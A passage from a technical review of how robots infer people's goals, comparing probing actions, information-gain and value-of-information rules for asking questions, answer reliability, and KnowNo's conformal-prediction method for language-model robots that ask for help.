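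In the 2026 adaptation, the robot had to infer the recipe itself. It took turns with the person, looked two moves ahead, and earned a reward for actions that fit the most likely recipe. Its 11.0 extra steps show the danger of acting on an early best guess when many recipes are still possible, but they are weak evidence about Bayesian Delegation in the setting it was designed for.

The information-gain baseline matters more, because the study presents critical decision points as an improvement on it. Sadigh and colleagues average the information gain over the possible hidden states and count only the person's response as evidence. The cooking version compares the recipe probabilities at the root of the tree with those at its endpoints and picks the endpoint with the lowest combined cost, so it uses the best case instead of an average.

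The paper also doesn't make clear whether the baseline's estimate of the recipe takes into account the robot's own imagined actions. If it does, fetching an onion makes the onion recipes look more probable although the person has done nothing. The baseline behaved much like this on a physical robot, fetching an onion while the person was making a kale and tomato smoothie. Ghose and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the method narrowing down the recipes without checking whether it is converging on the right one. But a correct calculation of expected information gain doesn't count certainty that comes only from the robot's own actions. In the parfait example, it ranks the spoon above the sugar without any generality term.

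Sadigh and colleagues had predicted that their method would behave differently when applied to goals. They expected a robot sharing control with a person to commit to one goal so that the person's approval or objection would clarify which goal was right. The simulated cook never objects and just takes the next valid step, so a robot that commits to the wrong recipe doesn't get the correction that would make committing useful. The baseline did include a reward for actions that fit the most likely recipe, but its description doesn't include that reward's weight.

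The gap between 0.70 and 7.02 extra steps is therefore good evidence that general help beats premature specific help in this kitchen, but it doesn't show that critical decision points are better than information gain. Testing this would require a baseline that averages over the person's responses, learns only from them, and has a carefully tuned penalty for useless moves.

### A physical kitchen and a game of hide-and-seek

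The team also ran two case studies with a robot arm and artificial ingredients, with coloured beads in place of liquids. One of the researchers played the human partner and described each action aloud, so the robot didn't have to recognize them by sight.

| Recipe | Full method | Information gain | Without history | Bayesian Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kale and tomato smoothie | 1 extra step | 7 | 7 | 10 |
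| Nut and chocolate parfait | 3 extra steps | 8 | 8 | 10 |

For the smoothie, the robot using the full method began with yogurt and water and had inferred the recipe with certainty by step 10. For the parfait, it incorrectly inferred a version with fruit and fetched unneeded strawberries and blueberries. These trials show that the planner can run on a real robot, but not how people unfamiliar with the method would behave.

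The set-up made the robot's job easier in several ways. The true recipe was always on its list, and the person never changed recipes or made a mistake. If someone were cooking an unlisted dish, the robot would probably give confident help with the wrong one. The robot and the person also took strict turns, and neither could wait. In the parfait example, if the robot fetches the spoon and the person then fetches the oats, no common step is left and the robot has to guess. A real assistant could pause there, but a real person could also pause, and might let the robot finish the routine work.

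In hide-and-seek, the hider has a reason to conceal the goal. Two small wheeled robots play on a map divided into cells, and each sees only what is in front of its camera. The hider, which a person or a simulated person controls, heads for a secret hiding place. The seeker knows the possible strategies, between six and eight for each simulated map, and has worked out in advance the cells where they diverge. Its planner minimizes

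C = (λ₁ · C_task + λ₂ · C_CDP) / b(g)

where C_task includes the distance between the two robots, C_CDP is the distance from the hider's predicted position to the nearest critical decision point, and b(g) is the belief in the strategy that produced the prediction. Dividing by b(g) makes futures that rely on an unlikely strategy more costly.

The seeker shows itself to make the hider break off its route and dodge, which can bring the hider to a critical decision point. The seeker then moves out of sight and watches which way the hider goes next. Chasing the hider directly works badly because the seeker keeps coming into view, and the hider's repeated dodges conceal its original route.

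The steering seeker caught the hider faster on all four simulated maps than seekers that explored at random or minimized their distance to the hider. With physical robots, the team ran five trials for each of six strategies. The steering seeker needed 27 steps on average, while random exploration took 39 more and direct pursuit 24 more. The 2026 paper repeats these results from the 2024 paper rather than replicating them.

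Neither comparison strategy was meant to gather information, so the experiment shows that probing works better than wandering or chasing but doesn't compare ways of probing. A researcher drove the physical hider according to an assigned strategy, and the simulated hider always dodged in the same way. A player who could dodge in any direction, or who noticed what the seeker was doing, would be harder to steer.

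### Drawing clearer commands from a user

Better evidence comes from assistive robots tested with people who were not running the study. Someone with a severe motor impairment may control a robot arm with head switches or by sipping and puffing on a tube. These devices can move the arm in only one or two directions at a time, so the user keeps switching between control modes. If the robot can infer the user's target, it can take over part of the movement.

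*Mode Switch Assistance To Maximize Human Intent Disambiguation* (Gopinath and Argall, 2017) introduced inverse legibility, in which the robot sets up the situation so that the user's commands are easier to interpret. This reverses ordinary legibility, in which a robot moves so that a watcher can tell its goal. If two cups stand side by side, a command to move the arm left or right reveals which one the user wants, but a command to raise it does not.

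In a later version, described in Gopinath and Argall's *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (2020), the robot simulated motion in each direction and predicted how its probabilities for the possible targets would change. It scored each direction by the highest resulting probability, the gap between the top two, the differences among all the probabilities, and how fast they would continue to separate. The robot switched to the control mode whose directions had the highest total score. Users chose when to trigger this switch by pressing a button.

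Eight participants used a real robot arm to reach for objects and to pour from a cup. With the head switches, the option to request a suggested control mode significantly reduced button presses. With a joystick, people made fewer manual switches, but the presses needed to request help offset this reduction. Completion times did not differ significantly. Participants succeeded in 148 of 160 trials with the option and 94 of 96 without it. There were too few failures to tell whether the option made failure more likely. Participants mostly requested help early in a trial, when the robot had the least information, though some immediately left the suggested mode without using it.

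Gopinath, Thompson and Argall (2022), in *Information Theoretic Intent Disambiguation via Contextual Nudges for Assistive Shared Control*, let the robot change its position as well as its control mode. When the entropy of its belief is above a threshold, it moves to the nearby state s with the highest value of

D(s) = I(command; goal | s) − λ · Σ_g b(g) · distance(g, s)

The first term, the mutual information, equals the expected information gain from the user's next command. The other term favours states close to the likely goals. When the entropy is below the threshold, the robot moves toward the most likely goal.

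Suppose one goal is up and to the left of the robot and the other is up and to the right. A user in the vertical mode will command "up" for either goal. If the robot first rises level with both and switches to the horizontal mode, the user's next command must be left or right. As in the kitchen, the robot does the part that serves both goals and leaves the choice between them to the person. How much the robot learns from that choice depends on how reliably the device registers it. A perfect device would supply 1 bit, but one that records the opposite command 10% of the time would supply only 0.53 bit. Gopinath and colleagues measured each participant's own errors with the sip-and-puff device and included them in the calculation.

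Nine people then steered a simulated robot toward one of three or four goals, for a total of 432 trials. The comparison robot also took turns with the user and moved within the same small neighbourhood, but it always headed for the most likely goal. This comparison tests probing more strictly than one with a stationary robot, because both robots moved and learned from the user's commands.

With the probing robot, people switched modes less often, took fewer turns, spent a smaller share of the time operating the device and finished sooner. All four differences were statistically significant. The success rates were close, at 93.05% and 90.2%, and workload ratings did not differ significantly. On average, participants rated the probing robot higher for working out their goal quickly, but the comparison robot higher for helping them move toward it. They may have judged help by whether each movement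 brought them closer to the goal, and the probing robot sometimes moves to where it can interpret the next command more clearly instead.

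## Asking a question instead of probing

An assistive robot that repositions itself to make a user's next command clearer could often just ask which cup the user wants. The answer is an observation that changes the robot's belief by Bayes' rule, just as a driver's response to a drift does, but answering takes the user's time and attention. The robot has to decide whether to ask, what to ask and how far to trust the answer.

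### Whether to ask

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a cooking assistant that hears a loose preference, such as "something sweet and healthy", and combines it with the person's actions to guess the dish. It needs no list of recipes, because a language model proposes the candidates. The interruption cost, the burden of a question expressed as a number, is highest just after the robot has asked something and then falls in a straight line:

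C(t) = C_max − (C_max − C_min) · Δt / T

Here Δt is the time since the last question, and after time T the cost stays at C_min. The robot asks when

H(g) > C(t) · log n

where H(g) is the entropy of its belief over goals and n is the number of plausible goals. Since log n is the highest entropy that n goals can have, C(t) works as a fraction of the maximum uncertainty.

Suppose the cost of asking falls from 0.9 to 0.3 over the six steps after a question, and the robot gives one dish a probability of 0.7 and three others 0.1 each. The entropy is 1.36 bits out of a possible 2, or 68% of the maximum. Two steps after the last question, the cost is 0.7, which is still above 0.68, so the robot doesn't ask. One step later, the cost has fallen to 0.6, so the robot asks.

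Ghose and colleagues scale the cost by log n because they consider an answer more valuable when there are more goals to tell apart, but the scaling has the opposite effect. Two equally likely dishes leave 1 bit of uncertainty and sixteen leave 4 bits. Each is the maximum for that number of dishes, so the robot treats the two cases alike.

A more serious problem is that entropy doesn't measure whether the answer would change what the robot does. If all sixteen dishes start with a pan of boiling water, the robot is as uncertain as it can be, so under the rule it asks. But it should boil the water whatever the answer is, so the value of information for that step is zero, and the person's next few actions may reveal the dish without a question.

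The rule can also stop the robot from asking when it should. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that the dish includes walnuts. Adding them to a dish that shouldn't have them loses 100 units, and leaving them out of one that should loses 10. On average, adding them loses 5 units and leaving them out loses 9.5, so a reliable answer would be worth 5 units. But the robot would never ask, because the entropy is only 29% of its maximum, just under the lowest cost in the example.

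Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the rule this criticism suggests. Their agent estimates how much each question would improve its final decision, subtracts a fixed penalty for asking, and asks the best one only if the result is positive. They tested the rule on language-model agents rather than robots, in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

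The exceptions occurred when the penalty for asking was high. In a game that mixed animals (1 point for a correct guess) with diagnoses (10 points), the agent scored 5.01 against 3.65 for the best alternative when the penalty was 0.05 per question. When the penalty was 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the first agent should have stopped asking at that penalty, so the model probably overestimated the value of the answers.

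The cooking assistant's results also suggest that certainty and usefulness do not always go together. In 967 simulated runs of recipes averaging 22.7 steps, the robot asked 1.94 questions per run.

| Version of the assistant | Steps at which its top guess was right | Mistaken steps per run |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 57.5% | 4.90 |
| Questions, small language model | 75.2% | 4.10 |
| Questions, large language model | 78.9% | 3.12 |

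With the small model, the robot identified the dish correctly much more often but made only about a sixth fewer mistakes, so much of what it learned may not have changed what it did. The paper also reports that the last wrong guess came only 6–7% of the way through a run. This is inconsistent with the top guess being wrong at more than a fifth of all steps, so the count of mistakes is the safer measure.

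Ghose and colleagues compared asking with not asking, but did not compare their rule for when to ask with any other. The simulations therefore show that questions help, but not that the rule picks good moments for them. The team also ran three trials on a real robot arm, which needed 12 to 14 seconds to compute each step.

### What an interruption costs

There is little data for choosing C_max and C_min. Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*, measured how a robot's questions affected 30 people aged 18 to 22. Each person memorized ten words, walked across an eight-metre square to one of four stations, and wrote the words down with a pen that the robot brought. Every station needed a different pen. In 15 trials per person, while the person was walking, the robot asked where they were going.

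The questions barely affected how many words people remembered, but people rated the robot as significantly less helpful when it asked them. A designer who based the penalty for interrupting only on lost performance would therefore set it too low.

But the design may exaggerate the dislike. A hidden operator controlled the robot, which always brought the right pen whatever the person replied, so people never saw that answering helped. Everyone also did the single trial without a question first, before 15 more rounds of memorizing words could tire them.

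### Asking more often

A robot that works with someone for days can ask early and use the answers later. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, simulated this with 10 artificial people in five household scenes. Each day had 12 one-hour steps, and at each step the robot could ask about the person's general intention, about the specific help needed, or about neither. The team compared eight ways of deciding when to ask, along with robots that never asked, and scored them by

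clarification utility = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

Robots that asked questions generally helped better than robots that didn't, but asking more often did not reliably improve the help. A language model given two worked examples of the decision asked most often, and it was accurate about specific tasks but weaker on people's intentions. The same model without examples also asked often but gained less from it. Two policies that learned from feedback were about as accurate with fewer questions. They tended to ask a lot at first and then rely on what they had learned. Some cautious policies asked too little and acted on guesses that a question would have corrected.

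The simulated people always gave the true answer, so wrong answers can't explain the wasted questions. The robots must have asked about things they already had right, or things that made no difference.

The score oddly penalizes questions more when the robot is more accurate without them. If a robot is right 60% of the time without asking, asking one question every two steps has to raise its accuracy to 90% just to keep the same score. A robot that is right 30% of the time needs to reach only 45% when it asks at the same rate, although its questions interrupt the person just as much.

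The reward that trained one of the learned policies has a similar quirk. Acting without a question scores 1 if the action is correct and −1 if it is wrong. Asking scores 1 − c if the question was needed and −c if it wasn't, where c is the penalty for asking. If q is the chance that acting now would be a mistake, asking scores q − c on average and acting scores 1 − 2q. If each step is judged alone, the robot should ask only when q exceeds (1 + c)/3. Even with no penalty for asking, it should ask only when the chance of a mistake exceeds one in three, because the reward gives no credit for a correct action that follows an unneeded question.

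### How people decide whether to ask

People make the same choice all the time, and Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) studied how in *Act or Clarify?*. In one experiment, 125 people answered on behalf of someone else, such as a bartender whose customer asks, "What drinks do you have?" They could list everything, list only the soft drinks or only the cocktails, or ask what the customer wanted. The researchers varied whether the customer's taste was predictable and whether each category held two drinks or four.

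With the long list, where naming every drink was tedious, uncertainty about the customer made people more likely to ask (log-odds effect 1.58, 95% interval 0.75 to 2.48). With the short list, uncertainty made no clear difference to asking (−0.21, −0.99 to 0.58), and uncertain people tended to name every drink instead.

Tsvilodub and colleagues explain this with expected regret, the average loss from acting now instead of with full information. It is the same quantity as the value of certainty about a driver's type. In their model,

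P(ask) = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ · (regret − c)))

where c is the level of regret at which asking becomes as likely as not, and τ sets how sharply people respond to it. Putting the fitted averages into the formula gives a 62% chance of asking when the list is long and the customer unpredictable, and 49% when the customer is predictable. With the short list it gives 44% either way, because listing everything is then the best option in both cases and loses very little.

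The other experiment had 120 participants, two of whom the researchers excluded for failing attention checks. Participants read instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!", set in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to respond in various ways. Some mistakes were trivial, like opening the wrong cabinet, and others were serious, like breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

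| Change in the situation | Rating for asking | Rating for acting directly |
|---|---|---|
| From no uncertainty to a little | +19.9 | −25.9 |
| From a little uncertainty to more | 0.0 | −7.9 |
| From trivial mistakes to serious ones | +4.5 | −6.6 |

People were inclined to ask when they had any doubt, and more doubt did not make them more inclined. Higher stakes had a real effect, but a much smaller one than a regret calculation would predict for a sledgehammer. Direct action kept falling, which may be partly due to the rating method, since people with three cabinets had to spread their ratings over more actions.

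The experiments did not vary how burdensome it was to ask, and participants only imagined the situations. A robot that copied this pattern would ask whenever it was at all uncertain, and a robot in a kitchen is uncertain most of the time.

### Choosing the question

Suppose someone tells a robot "bring me the mug" and there are four mugs, each equally likely to be the one they mean. Two are red and two are blue, while three are round and one is square. The robot starts with 2 bits of uncertainty.

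| Question | How the answers split the mugs | Average uncertainty left (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Gain if the robot counts both answers as equally likely (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red or blue? | 2 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Round or square? | 3 and 1 | 1.19 | 0.81 | 1.21 |

Asking about colour gains more information because it splits the mugs evenly. If the robot can keep asking two-way questions until it is certain, it needs 2 questions if it starts with colour and an average of 2.25 if it starts with shape. But if it can ask only one question before picking a mug, either question gives it a 50% chance of being right. Information gain measures progress toward certainty, which matters less when the robot can't ask another question.

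The cooking assistant built by Ghose and colleagues chooses questions by their expected reduction in entropy, but it treats all answers as equally likely. The last column shows the effect of this simplification. Here, shape would rank above colour, and a question with two possible answers would score 1.21 bits, although its answer can carry at most 1 bit.

The calculation so far assumes that the person can answer. Suppose the four mugs are also made of four different materials. Asking about the material would gain the full 2 bits from someone who knew it. If people name the right material only 70% of the time and their mistakes are spread evenly over the other three, the gain drops to 0.64 bit. The colour question still gains 0.71 bit if people get it wrong 5% of the time.

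*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) builds this into the choice of question by defining information gain as the robot's uncertainty about what the answer will be, minus the person's uncertainty when giving it. The best question is one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person finds obvious. However, the robot needs to know how often people get each kind of question wrong. If it assumes perfect answers, it will ask about the material.

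In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) showed 1,200 people a picture of an everyday object, hid the picture, and asked them to rank the object's features by how memorable and useful they were for identifying it. Text ranked first for books and drinks, and colour ranked first for cups. Size and material ranked low for every kind of object.

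Their method asks about the feature with the highest information gain and uses the ranking to break ties. They tested it on 120 scenes photographed on a university campus. They compared it with two versions in which the question was written by a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together. For each scene, people answered all three questions and ranked them from 1 (easiest) to 3 (hardest).

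| How the robot chose its question | Right object after one answer | Average ease rank |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrote any question it liked | 79.4% | 2.67 |
| Model picked one feature itself | 73.7% | 1.97 |
| Information gain, with ties broken by ease | 88.5% | 1.36 |

Without guidance, the model often listed several objects by name and asked which one to bring. People found a short choice between colours easier.

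Neither comparison method used information gain, so the experiment can't show how much the ease ranking added. The ranking also only breaks ties, so a feature that people struggle to name would still be chosen if it were slightly more informative. The scenes were favourable too, because the team chose ones that a single well-chosen question could resolve and left out objects that the model failed to detect. The team has not yet tested the method on a robot or over several questions.

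### How far to trust the answer

A robot that treats every answer as true can permanently rule out the right object. Suppose there are two red mugs and two blue ones, the person says "red", and such answers are wrong 5% of the time. The robot should then give each red mug a probability of 0.475 and each blue one 0.025. If the person rejects both red mugs, the robot can still turn to the blue ones because it hasn't ruled them out.

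People answer some questions wrongly far more often than others. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), which examined online product search, found a few questions that people almost always answered wrongly. People took longer when they were unsure, but wrong answers took about as long as right ones, so a robot could not detect a mistake from hesitation.

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, put unreliable answers into the decision to ask. Their simulated robot has failed at a task and must work out why, which is a different problem from inferring intent, but the arithmetic carries over. The right repair costs 1 unit, a wrong repair adds 10, and a question costs 3. The person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful reply 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. If the robot's own diagnosis is right with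 probability p, the expected costs are

acting: p · 1 + (1 − p) · 11 = 11 − 10p

asking: 3 + 0.80 · 1 + 0.05 · 11 + 0.15 · (11 − 10p) = 6 − 1.5p

The two are equal at p ≈ 0.59, and the robot should ask when p is below that. The threshold rises to 0.82 if the penalty for asking is 1 unit and falls to 0.24 if it is 6 units. At 10 units, the robot should never ask.

Pathak and Krishna gave this choice to vision-language models, which asked at the same rate even when the penalty for asking changed fourfold. The models' stated confidence also did not predict whether their diagnoses were right. When they asked, four of the models were right 70–81% of the time, roughly as often as the person answering.

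In this set-up the robot adopts whatever cause the person names, but it could do better by weighing the answer against its own evidence. Suppose there are only two possible causes, the robot is justifiably 90% sure of one, and the person names the other. The person is 16 times as likely to name that cause when it is true as when it is false, so the robot should now favour it, with a probability of 0.64. If the robot had been 95% sure, it should have kept its own diagnosis, which would still have been slightly more likely.

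### Asking compared with probing

| | Asking | Probing |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | The person must hear, understand and be able to reply | The person must perceive the robot's movement and be free to respond |
| Time | Usually several seconds, plus any time the robot takes to form the question | A second or two for a nudge in traffic, several turns in a shared task |
| Burden | Breaks into what the person is thinking about | May make the person brake, wait or move aside |
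| Openness | The person knows what the robot wants to learn and can explain, refuse or mislead | The person may not notice the test and can't correct a misreading |
| Hidden states it suits | Goals and preferences that the person knows and will state | Attention, driving style and willingness to yield |

Direct comparisons of asking and probing are scarce. In a simulation where the robot knew all 30 possible recipes, Ghose and colleagues compared their assistant with an earlier planner that steers people to critical decision points without speaking. The silent planner made 2.12 mistakes per run on average, while the assistant made none and asked an average of 1.23 questions. But the assistant made only 0.12 mistakes when it asked nothing, probably in part because the person volunteered a preference at the start, which may have helped more than the questions did.

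A robot is sometimes unsure what a person wants because it can't see enough of the scene. In *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, Liu and Yang (2026) had a robot arm move its camera before deciding whether to speak. They ran four methods once each on nine tabletop scenes. When a label was hidden or too small to read, a new view settled which object the instruction meant. Robots that asked from a fixed view also identified the object, but they needed the person to answer. When two requested items lay outside the first view, only the robot that moved its camera found them. The robot still had to ask which medicine a person wanted, because no camera angle could show that.

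Asking works well for a goal such as the choice of medicine, because the person knows the answer and usually has no reason to hide it. But even if a car changing lanes could ask the driver alongside whether they would yield, the answer might not be useful. A driver in a hurry could say no to keep their place, and another might not have decided yet.

Attention is even harder to ask about. Drivers absorbed in a phone may not realize how little of the road they are seeing, and those who do may not admit it. Even an honest answer would be out of date, because the question would make the driver look up.

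## Calibrated requests for help by robots that follow language instructions

A person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. If the robot doesn't ask which one the person means, it may microwave the metal bowl, but a robot that asks about every instruction is a nuisance.

The rules described so far weigh the benefit of a question against the burden of interrupting someone, which the designer has to guess. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) lets the designer choose an acceptable error rate instead. Its method, KnowNo, makes the robot ask for help whenever it can't narrow its options to one at that rate.

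### From an instruction to a list of options

KnowNo plans with a large language model. It gives the model a text description of the objects on the counter, the person's instruction and a few worked examples. The model writes four different options for the next step, such as putting the plastic bowl in the microwave or putting the metal one in. KnowNo adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five, labels them A to E and prompts the model for the correct letter. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or symbol, so KnowNo uses the probabilities of the five letters, scaled to add up to one, as the model's confidence in each option.

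Scoring each option's letter instead of its full sentence avoids a bias against long options. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so a long option scores low even when it is right. In a simulated task whose options varied a lot in length, a robot that scored whole sentences asked for help every time, while one that scored letters asked 79% of the time.

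A model's confidence scores can still be badly wrong, since it may give 90% confidence to options that are right only 60% of the time. KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns any confidence score into a set of options with a known chance of including the right one.

### A calibration with 19 examples

Conformal prediction needs a calibration set, a collection of N past examples in which somebody has marked the right option. The score of each example is one minus the model's confidence in that option, so a high score means that the model gave the right option little credit. For an error rate ε, the cut-off is

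q = the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest score

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 examples and an error rate of 15%, 20 × 0.85 = 17, so q is the 17th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.7. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option in which the model's confidence is at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The options it keeps are its prediction set.

If the model assigns a probability of 0.52 to the plastic bowl and 0.36 to the metal one, both reach the 0.3 threshold, so the prediction set contains both bowls and the robot asks for help. If the model gives more weight to the risk of microwaving metal and assigns 0.80 to the plastic bowl, the set contains only that bowl and the robot acts. If no option reaches 0.3, the set is empty and the robot also asks for help.

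The method works because the new situation is drawn from the same source as the 19 examples. When all 20 scores are ranked, the new one is therefore equally likely to occupy any of the 20 places. It has a 17 in 20 chance of being among the 17 lowest, in which case the right option has a confidence of at least 0.3 and the robot keeps it. This holds even if the model's confidences are inaccurate. A poor model gives the right option low confidence more often, which raises the cut-off q, enlarges the prediction sets and makes the robot ask for help more often.

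The 85% is only an average over all the calibration sets the robot might have drawn. With just 19 examples, an unlucky set produces a cut-off that is too strict, and about one set in a hundred would leave the true chance of keeping the right option below 63%. With 400 examples, that figure rises to about 81%. Ren and colleagues used 400 and set a slightly stricter internal error rate, so that the chosen target would hold for 99% of calibration sets. Labelling the examples took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. An error rate as low as 1% requires at least 99 examples, because with fewer the formula selects a position beyond the end of the list of scores.

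### From the right option to a finished task

If the right option is the only one in the robot's prediction set, the robot carries it out. If the set also contains other options, a person picks the right one. The robot therefore fails only when the set leaves out the right option. This happens at most 15% of the time, so with a person available to help, the robot is guaranteed to complete at least 85% of tasks.

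A task with several steps is harder because one mistake makes the whole task fail. If a robot had an independent 85% chance of keeping the right option at each of three steps, it would keep all three only 61% of the time. Each action also changes what the robot faces next, so the steps are not independent samples from one distribution. KnowNo therefore treats a whole task as one example and scores it by the lowest confidence the model gives to the right action at any step. If the model gives the right actions 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the task's score is 0.4. A cut-off calibrated on these scores keeps the right action at every step in at least 85% of tasks. The calibration tasks assume that all earlier steps went correctly, but the guarantee still holds because a robot departs from the correct sequence only by making a mistake, and that task is already counted among the 15% allowed to fail.

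The guarantee is an average over all instructions, so a robot can meet it while often failing on ambiguous ones. If three quarters of instructions are clear and the robot always gets them right, it can meet an 85% target while succeeding on only 40% of the ambiguous ones. Ren and colleagues report a case of this kind. Someone asked the robot to put the soda in the drawer when there were two drawers, and the model's bias toward the top one left it as the only option. The robot chose it without asking and happened to be right. If the person had meant the other drawer, the robot would have made a mistake.

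The error rate also counts every failure equally, so bringing the wrong soda counts as much as heating a metal bowl. A designer could set a lower error rate for dangerous tasks, but within any one setting the robot ignores the consequences of a mistake. A rule based on the value of information accounts for these consequences, but it relies on the robot's probabilities being right.

### What the robots achieved in 2023

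Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on physical robots using 2023 language models, mainly Google's PaLM 2. In one test, a robot arm sorted three toy foods onto two plates to match a person's tastes, about which it had only partial information. In the other, a mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched objects, put them away or threw them out. The main comparison method added options in order of confidence, highest first, until their total confidence passed a target. The researchers tuned that target so both methods would choose the right plan equally often, then compared how much help each needed.

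| Test | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Sorting | Adding up confidences | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| Sorting | No help | 41% | 38% | 0 |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen | Adding up confidences | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| Kitchen | No help | 62% | 51% | 0 |

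Help nearly doubled the success rate in sorting, and KnowNo met its 75% target for correct plans almost exactly. But to do so, it asked for help in nearly every trial, even though the target allowed a 25% error rate.

Many of the kitchen questions were also unnecessary. The instructions came in seven equally common types. Two were clear, such as a request for a Coke, and two more allowed any of several objects. At most three sevenths of the instructions, or 43%, therefore called for a question, but the robot asked one in about 67% of cases. At least roughly a third of its questions came from the model's shortcomings rather than from anything the person had left unsaid.

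A better model can reduce such questions without weakening the guarantee. When the researchers replaced PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the last letters on the list whatever they stood for, the robot still chose the right plan 87% of the time but had to ask for help in 86% of cases. *CoFineLLM* (2025) instead trains the language model to produce small prediction sets, which lowered the help rate below that of the methods it was compared with.

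Keeping sets small is a slightly different goal from asking few questions. A robot whose sets always contain two options asks every time, while one whose sets contain one option half the time and three the other half asks half as often, even though the average set size is the same. Ren and colleagues aim for small sets and name asking fewer questions as a goal for later work.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

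The ranking argument holds only if the new situation comes from the same source as the calibration examples. Ren and colleagues generated both from one list of objects and instruction types. For real use, they suggest that a robot could collect its examples in the user's home, with the user stating what they meant each time. But if the family later buys unfamiliar kitchenware and the right option falls below the cut-off for 40% of instructions, success drops to about 60%, and nothing in the method alerts the robot.

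The guarantee also depends on people answering truthfully and accurately, which the experiments assumed they would. KnowNo adopts whatever option the person picks, unlike a robot that weighs the reply against its own evidence. In the sorting test, it asked about 1.7 questions per trial. If people picked the wrong option 5% of the time, their mistakes would spoil roughly one trial in twelve.

The robot won't ask for help when a perception error hides the ambiguity. If the object detector misses the metal bowl, the text given to the language model mentions only one bowl, and the robot proceeds with confidence. In the sorting test, the detector had trouble telling dark toys apart, such as the peanut butter and the meat patty, so the researchers didn't put such pairs in the same trial.

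Finally, the robot must be able to carry out its plan. In the kitchen, its movements succeeded only about 86% of the time. Since it had the right plan in 87% of trials, it would be expected to complete about 75% of tasks, which is close to the 76% observed and well short of the 85% target. *LBAP* (2024), an early remedy, combines the language model's confidence in each action with a measure of whether the action is feasible.

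Some instructions don't fit a list of options. Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, distinguish ambiguity, where words have several distinct meanings, from vagueness, where a word has no sharp boundary. "Pick up the apple" is ambiguous if there are two apples. "Clean this table thoroughly" is vague, because no particular amount of wiping makes a table thoroughly clean. They conclude that KnowNo handles ambiguity but overlooks vagueness. That is slightly too harsh, since KnowNo's simulated tests did include vague phrases like "a few blocks". But KnowNo's researchers had decided in advance that "a few" meant either two or three, which turned a vague word into an ambiguous one.

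### Acting, asking or requesting retraining

If a robot can't insert a peg into a hole, asking which hole the person wants won't help. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) presents a robot that chooses between acting, asking a question, and requesting a demonstration to learn from.

Their robot starts from movements it can actually make. A control program trained on human demonstrations proposes ten possible movement sequences. A second program, called a world model, predicts what the cameras would see during each one, and a vision-language model describes each predicted outcome in words. These descriptions become the multiple-choice options, along with "none of the above". Conformal prediction then decides which options stay:

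- If a single movement remains, the robot carries it out.
- If two or more options remain, it asks the person what they want, rewrites the instruction to include the answer and checks the options again.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over the controls, and later trains on the corrections.

The vision-language model is overconfident when all ten proposals look alike. Suppose someone says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" and every proposed movement ends in the right-hand hole. Asked directly, the model is nearly certain that this is correct. Yuan and colleagues instead have it list what the person might mean, estimate how likely each meaning is, and then judge the options separately under each meaning:

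P(option) = Σ P(option | meaning) · P(meaning)

If the model assigns a 10% probability to the person being left-handed, "none of the above" now receives a probability of 0.1, because no proposed movement would suit a left-handed person. If that is enough to keep it in the set, the robot asks. When the person says "left", only "none of the above" remains, and the robot requests a demonstration.

Yuan and colleagues also changed the prediction set's guarantee. When several options are acceptable, KnowNo guarantees only that the set contains at least one of them, so the robot may choose one without asking. The newer method aims to include every acceptable option. This protects a person with an unstated preference, but the robot will also ask an unnecessary question when someone requests a soda and would be happy with either of two.

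The team calibrated the system on 80 combinations of starting scene and instruction, half of them ambiguous, with an error rate of 15%. In one test, a robot arm had to put a cup in one of two bins. It made 20 attempts with clear instructions and 20 with ambiguous ones.

| Version | Success, clear instructions | Success, ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Control program alone | 35% | 35% |
| Model picks a movement, no calibration | 80% | 50% |
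| Calibrated, with questions | 85% | 65% |
| Calibrated, with questions and retraining | 90% | 80% |

Calibration and questions mattered most when the instruction was ambiguous, although a gain of 15 percentage points here is only three attempts. Before retraining, the robot rightly held back and sought help in 25% of the ambiguous attempts and made a wrong move in 10%. After retraining, it never held back and made a wrong move in 20%. There were too few attempts to show that retraining made the robot reckless, but the results are a reason to count wrong actions separately from successes.

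The robot needed less human control than robots using two earlier ways of collecting corrections. In the cup task, people intervened for 6% of the robot's steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and chose when to intervene, and 16% when the robot called for help whenever several copies of its control program disagreed. But this measure counts a question and its answer as a single step, so talking to the robot appears to take almost no effort.

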